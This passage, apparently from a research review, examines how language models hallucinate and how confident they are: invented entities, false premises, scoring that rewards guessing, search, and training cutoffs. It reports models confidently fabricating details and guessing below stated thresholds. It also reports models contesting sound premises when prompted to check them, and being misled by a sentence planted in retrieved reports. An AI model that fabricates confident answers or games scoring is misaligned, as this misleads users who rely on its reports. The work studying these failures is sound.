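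Moderately strengthening the abstaining components cut wrongful answers by about a third but raised abstentions on answerable questions from 32% to 42%. Nguyen and colleagues had more success with a small classifier that takes each component's contribution as a separate input. It raised the accuracy of the decision to answer or abstain from 0.69 to 0.81 and cut needless abstentions to 13%. On two new sets of questions, it raised accuracy by about 7 points on average.

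Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these models have the relevant information but fail to act on it. However, when they removed the components that favoured answering, which should have made the models abstain more, 32% of decisions switched from abstaining to answering and only 3% switched the other way. The study also excludes wrong answers to answerable questions, so it doesn't directly test the mechanism that Ferrando and colleagues found for obscure names.

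### Facts that appear once in the training text

Gaps in a model's knowledge come from pretraining. In 2024, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that calibrated language models must produce some false statements, at a rate that depends on how many facts appear only once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that answer prompts and can abstain.

Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once. About 20% of new mentions would then concern people whose birthdays are not in the text, by a rule that goes back to Alan Turing. A base model imitates text, and a sentence that starts to give a birthday normally ends with a date. The model therefore writes a date for these people too, with about a one in 365 chance of being right.

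The theorem assumes facts without any pattern, each with a single correct answer that chance has picked from a list. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate is at least

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

Here $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears, with an answer, exactly once. $|E|$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, 364 for birthdays, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. With a singleton rate of 0.2 and 100 million examples, the error rate is at least $0.2-0.005-0.015-\delta$, or $0.18-\delta$. With the same singleton rate and a million examples, the lower bound is about $0.08-\delta$.

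The proof relates writing true statements to recognising them. Kalai and colleagues use a language model as a judge by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They test this judge on an even mixture of true statements and random false ones, and prove that the share of the model's own statements that are false is at least twice the judge's error rate, minus $\delta$ and small corrections. For facts the model has never seen, the judge is wrong about half the time, so nearly everything the model writes about them is false.

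The $\delta$ in this theorem compares the total probability that the model gives to its more likely statements with how often those statements occur in the training distribution. It does not measure the gap between confidence and accuracy. A base model with a $\delta$ of 0 can still express uncertainty in its probabilities, for example by giving each of 365 dates a probability of 0.003 and then writing one of them. The theorem therefore explains why base models make errors, but not why models are confident in them. Consistent with this, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models had low confidence on SimpleQA.

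A language model doesn't have to invent facts, either. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors, but it has a large $\delta$ because it doesn't imitate the training text. Post-training can make a model behave more like this program.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested Kalai and Vempala's earlier theorem on very simple models that predict each item from the one before it. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0 to 50%. This fits the theorem because miscalibration also rose, but it means the share of facts seen once is, by itself, a poor estimate of the error rate.

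Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies. For T5-Small, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. This worsened its calibration and cut false statements by about 40%, as expected from the theorem. In two versions of GPT-2, late repetition increased false statements, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8 to 10%. The models are small and old, and Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it, so a more independent test on larger models would be useful.

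Some invented facts have other causes. Books and articles are usually mentioned many times online, so few references should be singletons (facts that appear only once in the training data), yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store such details less reliably than a database. The theorem also averages over questions in the training distribution, so the error rate should be higher for someone who asks mainly about obscure people.

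### Tests that give no credit for abstaining

After pretraining, developers could train a model to abstain where it lacks knowledge, but Kalai and colleagues argue that popular tests discourage this. Of ten influential tests they examined, nine scored answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains invented facts. Kang and colleagues created the same incentive when they penalized abstaining as much as a wrong answer, which makes guessing worthwhile whenever it has any chance of being right.

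Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when told to always guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 21.8% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.2% |

The o4-mini model is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. Guessing on nearly all the questions it had skipped raised its accuracy by only 5.8 points, so skipping them had mostly avoided wrong answers.

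Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question. If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above $t$. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. Kang and colleagues used rewards of 2 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1.5 on this scale and gives a threshold of 0.6.

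They tried this on four leading models in February 2026, together with a simple error check: each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the answers inconsistent. The table shows SimpleQA scores, first for ordinary accuracy and then with a stated penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Penalty score | Penalty score with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
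| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score under the penalty. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject a method that prevents errors.

The models adjusted to the stated rule, but not enough. Grok 4 scored 0.22 when the prompt mentioned the penalty, and would have scored 0.02 under the same penalty if the prompt hadn't mentioned it. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. They still guessed on many questions where their chance of being right was well below the stated threshold.

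These experiments show that accuracy scores favour guessing, but they don't show how much current models guess because developers pursue such scores. GPT-5-mini abstains often, which shows that a developer can train a model to do so despite these scores. Human preferences may also encourage guessing, and changing how tests are scored would not remove that pressure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones, and that reward models learn this preference.

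Higher accuracy won't remove the incentive to guess either. Kalai and colleagues note that some questions have no answer a model could find, whatever its size or search tools. They acknowledge that stating the penalty in the prompt also has a practical limit, because chatbot users rarely say how sure they want the model to be before it answers.

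## Questions about things that do not exist and questions with false premises

When a question is about something invented, every specific answer is wrong, so a model's confidence in any such answer should be near zero. If no Ondari River exists, for example, a model should have almost no confidence in any date for its last flood. The same goes for questions with a false premise, such as how many eggs a tiger lays. It is harder to say how confident a model should be about a real fact, because a guess is sometimes right. Many models can tell that a name is invented when asked directly whether the thing exists, but still supply details when the question assumes it does.

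### Two probabilities in one answer

An answer about a thing can only be right if the thing exists, so confidence in it should be the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{right})=P(\text{exists})\times P(\text{right}\mid\text{exists})$$

The Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival does not exist, but a model might give it a 0.1 chance of being real. If it were real, its host city would almost certainly be Melbourne, with a probability of, say, 0.95. The model's confidence in the answer "Melbourne" should then be 0.1 × 0.95, or 0.095. Its best guess for the year the festival began might have a probability of 0.08 if the festival were real, so its confidence in that year should be 0.1 × 0.08, or 0.008.

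A model that ignores the first factor would have a confidence of 0.95 in the city and 0.08 in the year. A user would then have reason to doubt the year but not the city. A confidence signal can therefore work on some questions about an invented thing and fail badly on others.

A calibrated model can give a nonzero probability that an unfamiliar festival exists, because no model's training data includes the name of every real festival. If one in ten of the unfamiliar festivals people ask about is real, that probability should be 0.1, and confidence in the reply "there is no such festival" should be 0.9. An experimenter therefore has to record which answer each confidence value refers to.

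*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Meta, uses questions about things that do not exist, because training data varies between models. One task generates new questions for every evaluation, so the names can't leak into later training data. The paper also distinguishes hallucination from factual error. A model whose training data ends in 2023 makes a factual error if it says that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo, which is out of date but consistent with its data. A description of Storyhouse, an invented bookshop in Hong Kong, is a hallucination because it has no basis in any data.

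### How PhantomBench invents and checks names

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, June 2026) tested models on 62,411 invented items. About 36,900 are terms from medicine, science and law, and about 25,500 are names of events, creative works and places.

To make a term, their program takes a real one and replaces half of its words, either with words from other terms or with blends of two words. For example, it joins parts of "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", and turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". To make a name, it attaches a rarer phrase to a common pattern from the same category. For example, it turns "Methods in", a common start for conference names, into "Methods in Intelligent Human".

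The program then searches for each item in Dolma, a public collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers, books and code. It tries four capitalization patterns and discards any item it finds. This can't prove that the remaining items don't exist, especially as Dolma's data ends in 2023. Two fluent English speakers rated a sample and found the invented terms about as plausible and specific as rare real ones. They found the invented names as plausible as real ones but less specific.

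Each prompt asks whether the item exists, what it means, or when or where it began or happened. Some prompts about terms also ask about their origin, uses or related concepts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each response abstained. Abstaining included expressing uncertainty, pointing out a problem with the question or asking for context. Any other response counted as a hallucination. On 120 responses, Gemini agreed with human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

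The scoring is strict for invented terms whose meaning follows from their parts. For example, if a model explained "levamisole dermatitis", without a caveat, as skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole, the response would count as a hallucination, even though the model had only interpreted the words. The hallucination rates for questions about meaning may therefore be somewhat too high.

### How often models answer anyway

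Jung and Gonen tested 21 models, six of which, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, were tested on the full set. On average, these six treated an invented item as real in 16.2% of cases when asked whether it exists, and in 33.4% when asked what it means. The rate varied widely between models. Across all prompts, it was 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.1% for Qwen2.5 7B, 33.9% for Mistral 7B and 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

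The table shows results on a subset of 1,200 invented names, as the percentage of responses that treated the name as real.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8 | 24 | 16 | 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 4 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Qwen3 32B | 8 | 24 | 33 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 86 | 77 | 85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5 | 62 | 56 | 80 |
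| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 4 | 58 | 38 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 29 | 33 | 36 |

GPT-OSS 20B is the clearest example of a model that leaves out the first factor. With low reasoning effort, it rarely said that an invented name was real, but it gave a location for 80% of them. Jung and Gonen conclude that models are more likely to invent information when a question presupposes that the thing exists.

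Every model tested on these names invented places more often than dates. This may be because many of the names contain a place, as in "London Runway International Auto Fashion Show", so the location would be easy to guess if the event were real. A date is usually harder to guess, so models may abstain more often when asked for one.

Larger models did not consistently hallucinate less. In the Qwen3 family, hallucinations became rarer from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter model hallucinated on names about as often as the smallest model. Llama 3 70B also hallucinated more than Llama 3 8B. Specialist training had mixed effects. On invented medical terms, MedGemma had a hallucination rate of 47%, against 90% for the general Gemma 3 model of the same size, but BioMistral had a rate of 76%, against 67% for the general Mistral model. On legal terms, the specialist model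 SaulLM had a rate of 90%, against 64% for Mistral.

The reasoning models in PhantomBench mostly did worse than the others, but this is weak evidence that reasoning was the cause. Jung and Gonen did not compare each reasoning model with a version that doesn't reason. They also counted only responses that reached a final answer, and GPT-OSS often ran out of space before finishing at higher effort. Among the responses that finished, those with medium effort contained fewer hallucinations than those with low effort.

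*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises, missing information or unknown answers. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less often on average than the models they came from. Their reasoning sometimes expressed uncertainty that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain.

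The 24% is an average over very different kinds of questions and may not hold for those with false premises. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained more often than GPT-4o on two of the false-premise datasets, though not in general. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that model size had almost no effect on abstention. In one model they followed through post-training, abstention fell during the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers, as one would expect if such rewards encourage guessing.

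### Caution about rare but real things

A model could avoid every hallucination in PhantomBench by abstaining on everything. To check for this, Jung and Gonen asked the same questions about common real concepts, which appear at least 500 times in Dolma. Most models abstained much less on these than on invented ones. But Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B, which had done best on the invented concepts, also tended to abstain more than other models on the common ones, so part of their success may come from a general tendency to abstain.

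Jung and Gonen also tested real but rare concepts, which appear at most 15 times in Dolma, and compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, prompt type and concept type. The correlation between the rates on invented and rare concepts was 0.755, compared with 0.322 between invented and common ones. When models abstained on invented or rare concepts, they often responded that they didn't know the concept, whereas on common concepts they more often treated the concept as real but responded that the question about it had no clear answer.

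Jung and Gonen therefore propose using invented concepts as a stand-in for rare ones, which are harder to collect and check. The correlation supports this for comparing models or prompts, but it doesn't mean the rates are equal. It also suggests that models have trouble distinguishing rare things from invented ones. An internal signal for familiar names, like the one Ferrando and colleagues found, would respond similarly to both. Training a model to abstain on invented names could therefore make it abstain on questions about obscure facts that it could answer correctly.

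Responses that abstain can still contain errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 such responses and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. In 11 of those 23, some of the claims were false.

PhantomBench measures whether a model abstains, not its numeric confidence. A model that abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.5 would get the same score whether its confidence in an invented festival was 0.01 or 0.49. The newest models tested are from 2025, so the results may not apply to the frontier models of late 2026.

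### Numeric confidence in invented things

Some experiments measure the probability of existence directly. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, ask a model whether something is real or fictional and start its reply with "It is". They then compare the probabilities of the two possible next words:

$$P(\text{exists})=\frac{P(\text{``real''})}{P(\text{``real''})+P(\text{``fictional''})}$$

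The average was 87 percentage points higher for real things than for invented ones in Qwen3-14B and 78 points higher in Llama 3.3 70B. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used the same method on Qwen3-8B with 24 pairs of the same type, such as the mineral olivine and the invented mineral orrenite. The average was 0.946 for real things and 0.008 for invented ones.

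Qwen3-8B separates real from invented things very well when asked whether they exist. In PhantomBench, the same model treated invented names as real in 4% of its responses to questions about existence, 16% for meaning and 19% for place. The two studies used different names, but their results are consistent with the model having a good estimate of whether something exists and not always using it.

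A model's estimate of whether something exists can also get worse after further training. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on synthetic documents that presented one false fact as true. The average probability the models assigned to invented things being real rose from 0.008 to 0.343, while the average for real things barely changed. Nutter and colleagues saw the same effect after training models on documents about invented companies and products. In Qwen3-14B, the gap between real and made-up things shrank from 87 to 31 points, even though the made-up things in the test had nothing to do with the documents. The gap shrank only to 70 points when they instead trained the base model and added the resulting change in weights to the post-trained model.

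*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) compared two confidence signals on 200 questions. Half had known answers, and the other half were about nonexistent people, fictional diseases, invented citations and future events. A response counted as right if it correctly answered an answerable question or abstained on an unanswerable one. Four post-trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters also stated how confident they were.

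Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, so wrong responses tended to have higher stated confidence than right ones. Mason and Anand report that confidence was highest on plausible-sounding inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. The scoring may partly explain the low AUROC. A model that abstained and stated low confidence would be scored as right with low confidence, which would lower the AUROC even though the model had behaved well.

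The average entropy of the next-token probabilities did better, with an AUROC of 0.757. In five other models, including the much larger DeepSeek-V3, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.88. But entropy failed on citations, where it was lower for invented references than for real ones. Mason and Anand suggest that a model can write a plausible citation fluently, whereas a real one requires specific details. Entropy also can't distinguish a routine "I don't know" from a well-known fact, because both consist of highly predictable tokens.

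Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, asked a small Gemma 2 model ordinary factual questions about real and invented countries. Token-probability confidence separated the real countries from the invented ones with an AUROC of 0.90. Invented countries are a favourable case for this signal, because the model has no facts about them and their names also give little indication of the answer. A signal that reflects only how well the name indicates the answer would still work here.

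### False premises about real things

Researchers have also collected questions in which every name is real but an assumption is false. Three such datasets, FalseQA, (QA)² and CREPE, date from 2023. FalseQA pairs false-premise questions with sound ones, and *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) uses a version with 687 of each. (QA)² contains questions with questionable assumptions. CREPE contains questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of the questions rest on a false assumption. Later collections include KG-FPQ, whose questions were generated from a database of facts, and CancerMyth, which covers patients' questions about cancer.

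CREPE is especially useful because its sound and unsound questions come from the same people and period. In many other datasets, unsound questions can be recognized by their wording. Wagner found that a simple classifier that used only the words in each question identified unanswerable questions in the SelfAware dataset with an AUROC of 0.87, but reached only 0.59 on CREPE.

Wagner tested five post-trained models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on 500 sound questions and 500 false-premise questions from CREPE. The table shows how well each signal separated the two kinds of question.

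| Signal | AUROC, lowest to highest of five models |
|---|---|
| Token-probability confidence | 0.49–0.58 |
| Stated chance of answering correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Model's rating of its own answer | 0.54–0.58 |
| Direct question about false assumptions | 0.43–0.67 |
| Trained probe on hidden states | 0.69–0.73 |

Token probabilities were almost useless for false-premise questions, although they scored 0.90 for invented countries. Wagner's explanation is that the small Gemma model assigns lower probabilities to its answers about countries it recognises as fictional, whereas models answer false-premise questions as fluently as sound ones. The length of the answers probably matters too, because CREPE calls for long explanations and an average over all their tokens would barely reflect a single assumption.

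Asking the models directly about false assumptions didn't help much. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average soundness score of 0.93 and false-premise questions 0.84, so it was far too confident in false premises.

Wagner then told two of the models to point out any false assumption instead of answering. Llama 3.1 8B contested no premises without this instruction. With it, the model contested 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones, in one case claiming that the antibiotic ointment Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B contested 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones, so it did not distinguish between them. The instruction made both models contest premises more often in general but did not help them find the false ones. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) also finds that weak premise checking makes ordinary question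 answering worse.

Giving the instruction only when a probe flagged the question worked better. When the probe flagged about a third of the questions, Llama 3.1 8B contested 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones. The corrections were often poor. When both models received the instruction on every question, an automatic check confirmed a correct objection to only 47% of the false premises for Llama and 61% for Qwen.

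*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model gave invented answers to 69% of 110 false-premise questions, at least 42 percentage points more than any of three comparable small models, and refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions. On ordinary factual questions, its confidence stayed near 100% almost regardless of accuracy.

The latest frontier models differ widely in how often they object to nonsensical questions. *BullshitBench v2*, by the developer petergpt, tests whether models object to 100 questions that make no sense. In the May 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chat model clearly objected to 34, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from all developers accepted such questions at least half the time until the second half of 2025,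 when Anthropic's Claude models began to object to more than 70%. Arena, a site that compares models, reports that the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models were far ahead of all others, and that extended reasoning made most other model families worse at detecting nonsense.

Anthropic also says Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. The difference between developers suggests that training can teach a model to object. But BullshitBench contains only nonsense questions, so a model that objected to everything, as Wagner's Qwen model nearly did, would score highly.

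### Web search as a check on existence

Some of these errors are unavoidable without outside information. Mason and Anand give the example of a question about what a Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model should report the study's conclusion with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$ if the study exists, and abstain with at least the same probability if it doesn't. A model given only the question can't do both when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5, because it responds in the same way in either case, and the probabilities of reporting a conclusion and abstaining would add up to at least $2(1-\varepsilon)$, which is more than 1.

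This proof treats the model as fixed. In practice, a well-known study would appear in the training data and change the model's weights, so the result matters mainly for things that the training data barely mentions. A model could still be calibrated, for example by stating a 30% chance that the study exists. To do better than a calibrated guess, it needs outside evidence, most obviously from web search.

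Jung and Gonen noticed that recent versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude often search the web before answering, and that this helps them abstain on invented concepts, probably because the search finds nothing. They did not measure the effect. They also list situations where search helps less. A search for a rare real term may return only a few pages, searches in languages other than English may miss things that exist, and hospitals or security agencies may not allow searches at all.

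*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without search on false-premise questions, such as how many eggs tigers lay, each matched with a similar answerable question. With search, accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 50.8% to 65.3%, but abstention on the false-premise questions fell from 69.6% to 60.7%.

More than half of the fall in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 83.4% to 33.7%. Without it, the average fell by about 4 points, from 67.8% to 64.1%, and two of the models improved slightly. Search did little harm to most models on questions with false premises, but it didn't help them recognise the premises as false either.

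These results are compatible with what Jung and Gonen noticed. The search tool in the experiment mostly returned the closest passages from a copy of Wikipedia, whether or not they answered the question. A search for tigers' eggs would return articles about tigers, which rarely mention that tigers don't lay eggs. A web search for an invented name is more likely to find nothing, which is evidence that the name is invented. Xie and colleagues found that models abstained much more often when the search results included passages indicating that the question had no answer.

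Search can also mislead a model if someone has written about the invented thing. In *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026), two models had to extract facts, such as who was responsible, from reports on cyberattacks. Each report included an added sentence that blamed an invented organisation. The models named that organisation in 73% and 96% of cases. Their average stated confidence in the false names was 98% and 86%, about the same as for the true ones. Sampling agreement on the false names was also high, at 0.89 for both models, because every sample drew on the same planted sentence.

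## Questions about events after the training data ends

A model without a search tool can't have read about events after its training data ends, so questions about them are almost certainly new to it. Models often give outdated answers to these questions with too much confidence, and their forecasts tend to be overconfident. It is less clear whether calibration gets worse at the cutoff itself, because few studies compare equally difficult questions from before and after it.

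### Why the cutoff is blurred

Developers usually state a model's knowledge cutoff as a month. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) lists May 2025 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, September 2025 for Grok 4.3 and December 2025 for GPT-5.5. But people keep writing about an event for years, so a model's training data contains only the earliest reports of events from the last few months before its cutoff.

A model's training sources can also end at different times. *Dated Data* (2024) tested this by measuring models' perplexity on newspaper articles from successive months. Perplexity is high when a model assigns a text low probability. For models trained on the Pile, a public text collection, it rose for New York Times articles from early 2020, the date of the collection's last web crawl. *LLMLagBench* (2025) instead used questions about dated news events and found several partial cutoffs within a single model.

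A model may give the wrong date for its own training cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes an August 2024 version of GPT-4o that gives its cutoff as October 2023 and denies knowledge of anything later, although its real cutoff may be a few months after that. The only strict limit is the model's release date, and even that doesn't hold if the developer later adds news to the instructions the model receives. Researchers also sometimes use different cutoffs for the same model. For DeepSeek R1, *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses July 2024, while *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses January 2025.

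### What good confidence would look like

The right level of confidence depends on whether the question is about a fact that has changed since training, a past event that is missing from the training data, or an event that has not happened yet.

| Case | Example | Good confidence | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed fact | Who coaches Paris Saint-Germain? | The chance that the last known answer still holds | Confidence in outdated answers |
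| Unseen event | Who won last month's final? | The chance that a guess is right | Abstention, and scores before and after the cutoff |
| Future event | Will the central bank cut rates next month? | How often such events happen, given the evidence | Calibration and Brier score once the outcome is known |

Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to a particular person having held a post when its training data ended, and such posts have a 20% chance of changing hands each year. Two years later, its confidence that the same person still holds the post should be 0.95 × 0.8², or about 0.61. This calculation requires the current date, the model's training cutoff and how often such posts change hands.

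A model's confidence in its answer about an event it hasn't seen should often be close to zero, but not always. *LLMLagBench* gives the example of a tennis semi-final between Aryna Sabalenka and Jessica Pegula, where a guess has a 50% chance of being right. Nobody knows the outcome of a future event, and a probability of 0.5 may be the best anyone can do. Forecasting studies usually record the probability of "yes", so a forecast of 0.2 means a confidence of 0.8 in "no".

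### Facts that have changed

Test sets such as TempLAMA (2022), StreamingQA (2022) and FreshQA (2023) measured how often models give outdated answers. In *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026), Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues also measured how confident models are in such answers. They asked six small post-trained models 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year. Llama 2, whose data ends in September 2022, named a former coach, Thomas Tuchel, instead of Luis Enrique when asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026.

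Entropy, which is high when a model is unsure, averaged 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for outdated answers and 2.93 for invented names. The models were less sure of outdated answers than of correct ones, but the two groups overlapped considerably. On average, 31% of outdated answers had higher confidence than the median correct answer, compared with an expected 50% if confidence had not fallen. A filter set at the 80th percentile of entropy let 55% of the outdated answers through.

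These figures may make the models look better than they are. Each question names a year, and "in 2026" could signal to a model that its information is old. A user who just asks who coaches the team doesn't provide that signal.

Elbadry and colleagues also tested whether any signal could be used to detect that a fact had changed, which is a different task from detecting whether an answer is right. Token probabilities, semantic entropy and existing correctness probes had average AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.57, close to chance. A probe trained on examples of changed and unchanged facts reached 0.83 to 0.95.

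A model has no information about changes that happened after its training data ended, so this probe must rely on indirect signs. Elbadry and colleagues find that the signal reflects competition between possible holders of a post, so the probe may partly recognise posts that often change hands. The signal also seems to depend on what each model has learned. When a post changed hands between two models' cutoffs, the probe for the older model gave the higher score in at least 97% of comparisons on identical questions. The year in the question could also explain this difference, since it came after one model's cutoff but not the other's.

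### Comparing events before and after the cutoff

Some models abstain when asked about events after their training data ends. In *LLMLagBench*, Mistral Small 3.2 refused nearly all questions about events from 2025, while other models invented answers. This difference is what one would expect if post-training determines whether a model guesses.

Researchers study how the training cutoff affects confidence by comparing questions from before and after it. Li, Wang and colleagues gave nine models 477 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The earlier questions had resolved before every model's cutoff, and the later ones had resolved after every model's cutoff. The models' average Brier score, where lower is better, rose from 0.11 on the earlier questions to 0.24 on the later ones, barely better than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 0.5. The later questions were only slightly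 harder for human forecasters, whose predictions from each question's first two weeks scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones.

A comparison of two models supports this. GPT-5.1's data ends in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's ends around the turn of the year.

| Questions resolved | GPT-5.1, Brier | DeepSeek-V3.2, Brier |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 0.204 | 0.136 |
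| After both cutoffs | 0.21 | 0.23 |

DeepSeek's score worsened by about 0.09 and GPT-5.1's by less than 0.01. Both models answered the same questions, so a change in difficulty can't easily explain why DeepSeek's score worsened so much more.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, found no such jump. They gave six models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. Four Claude models scored 0.196 to 0.220 on questions resolved by the end of 2024 and slightly better, 0.183 to 0.192, on questions resolved from mid-2025 onwards (lower is better).

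The later questions were probably easier. Two Qwen2.5 models also improved, by 0.021 and 0.030, even though both periods fall after their October 2023 cutoff, according to the paper. Three of the Claude models had cutoffs later than some of the "after" questions, so the fairest comparison is with Claude Opus 4.1, whose training data ends in March 2025. It improved by 0.028, about as much as the Qwen models, so training on text from the earlier period gave it no visible advantage.

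The two results may differ because they involve different kinds of events. Polymarket has many questions about cryptocurrency prices, weather and sport, whose outcomes may rarely appear in training text, while Metaculus tournaments lean towards major news. When Li, Wang and colleagues told the models to ignore what they knew, the gap between earlier and later questions was still 0.111 in geopolitics but only 0.010 in business. For the Claude models, the most traded Polymarket questions were no harder than the least traded ones before the cutoff, but were harder after it. So the cutoff seems to matter mostly for events that many people wrote about.

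A Brier score reflects both knowledge and calibration. The rise to 0.24 is not evidence of overconfidence, because a model that knew nothing about the later events, and therefore assigned each a probability of 0.5, would score about as badly. Li, Li and Cong measured the two separately for Claude Opus. After the cutoff, its calibration error, measured in squared units, fell from 0.023 to 0.012, so its probabilities became more accurate. Its resolution, which measures how well it tells likely events from unlikely ones, worsened from 0.048 to 0.034. The margins of error overlap, and this is only one model.

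Wu and colleagues turned scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions, including multiple-choice questions about which of four technical approaches would succeed. The table shows results on the multiple-choice questions without web search. Wu and colleagues report overconfidence directly, and adding it to accuracy gives the average confidence in the last column.

| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Overconfidence, before and after | Average confidence, before and after |
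|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 → 0.82 | 0.003 → −0.005 | 0.85 → 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.77 → 0.72 | −0.051 → −0.008 | 0.72 → 0.71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.246 → 0.332 | 0.92 → 0.90 |

GPT-5.4's confidence fell along with its accuracy, but the confidence of DeepSeek R1 and Claude barely changed as their accuracy fell. This made DeepSeek more overconfident, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.252 to 0.332. Claude had been underconfident before, so it moved closer to perfect calibration, and its ECE fell from 0.074 to 0.040.

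These differences are small and the groups contain only 119 to 381 events, so some of them may be due to chance. Wu and colleagues also did not match the questions for difficulty. On yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen, all three models were close to guessing even for events before their cutoffs. A model may not know about an event even if it took place before the model's cutoff.

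There is therefore little direct evidence, and there seem to be no comparable studies of token probabilities or sampling agreement. The design that Li, Wang and colleagues used for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 would work for any of these signals. A researcher would compare how much each model's overconfidence grows from the period covered by only one model's training data to the period covered by neither's.

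### Forecasts of events still to come

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, asked five models about 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. The questions all resolved in October or November 2025, after the models' stated cutoffs. Nel gave the models no search results and prompted them to be calibrated.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Wrong when above 90% confident |
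|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.693 | 0.738 | 0.045 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.643 | 0.737 | 0.094 | 15% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.671 | 0.794 | 0.123 | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.653 | 0.801 | 0.148 | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.657 | 0.817 | 0.160 | 32% |

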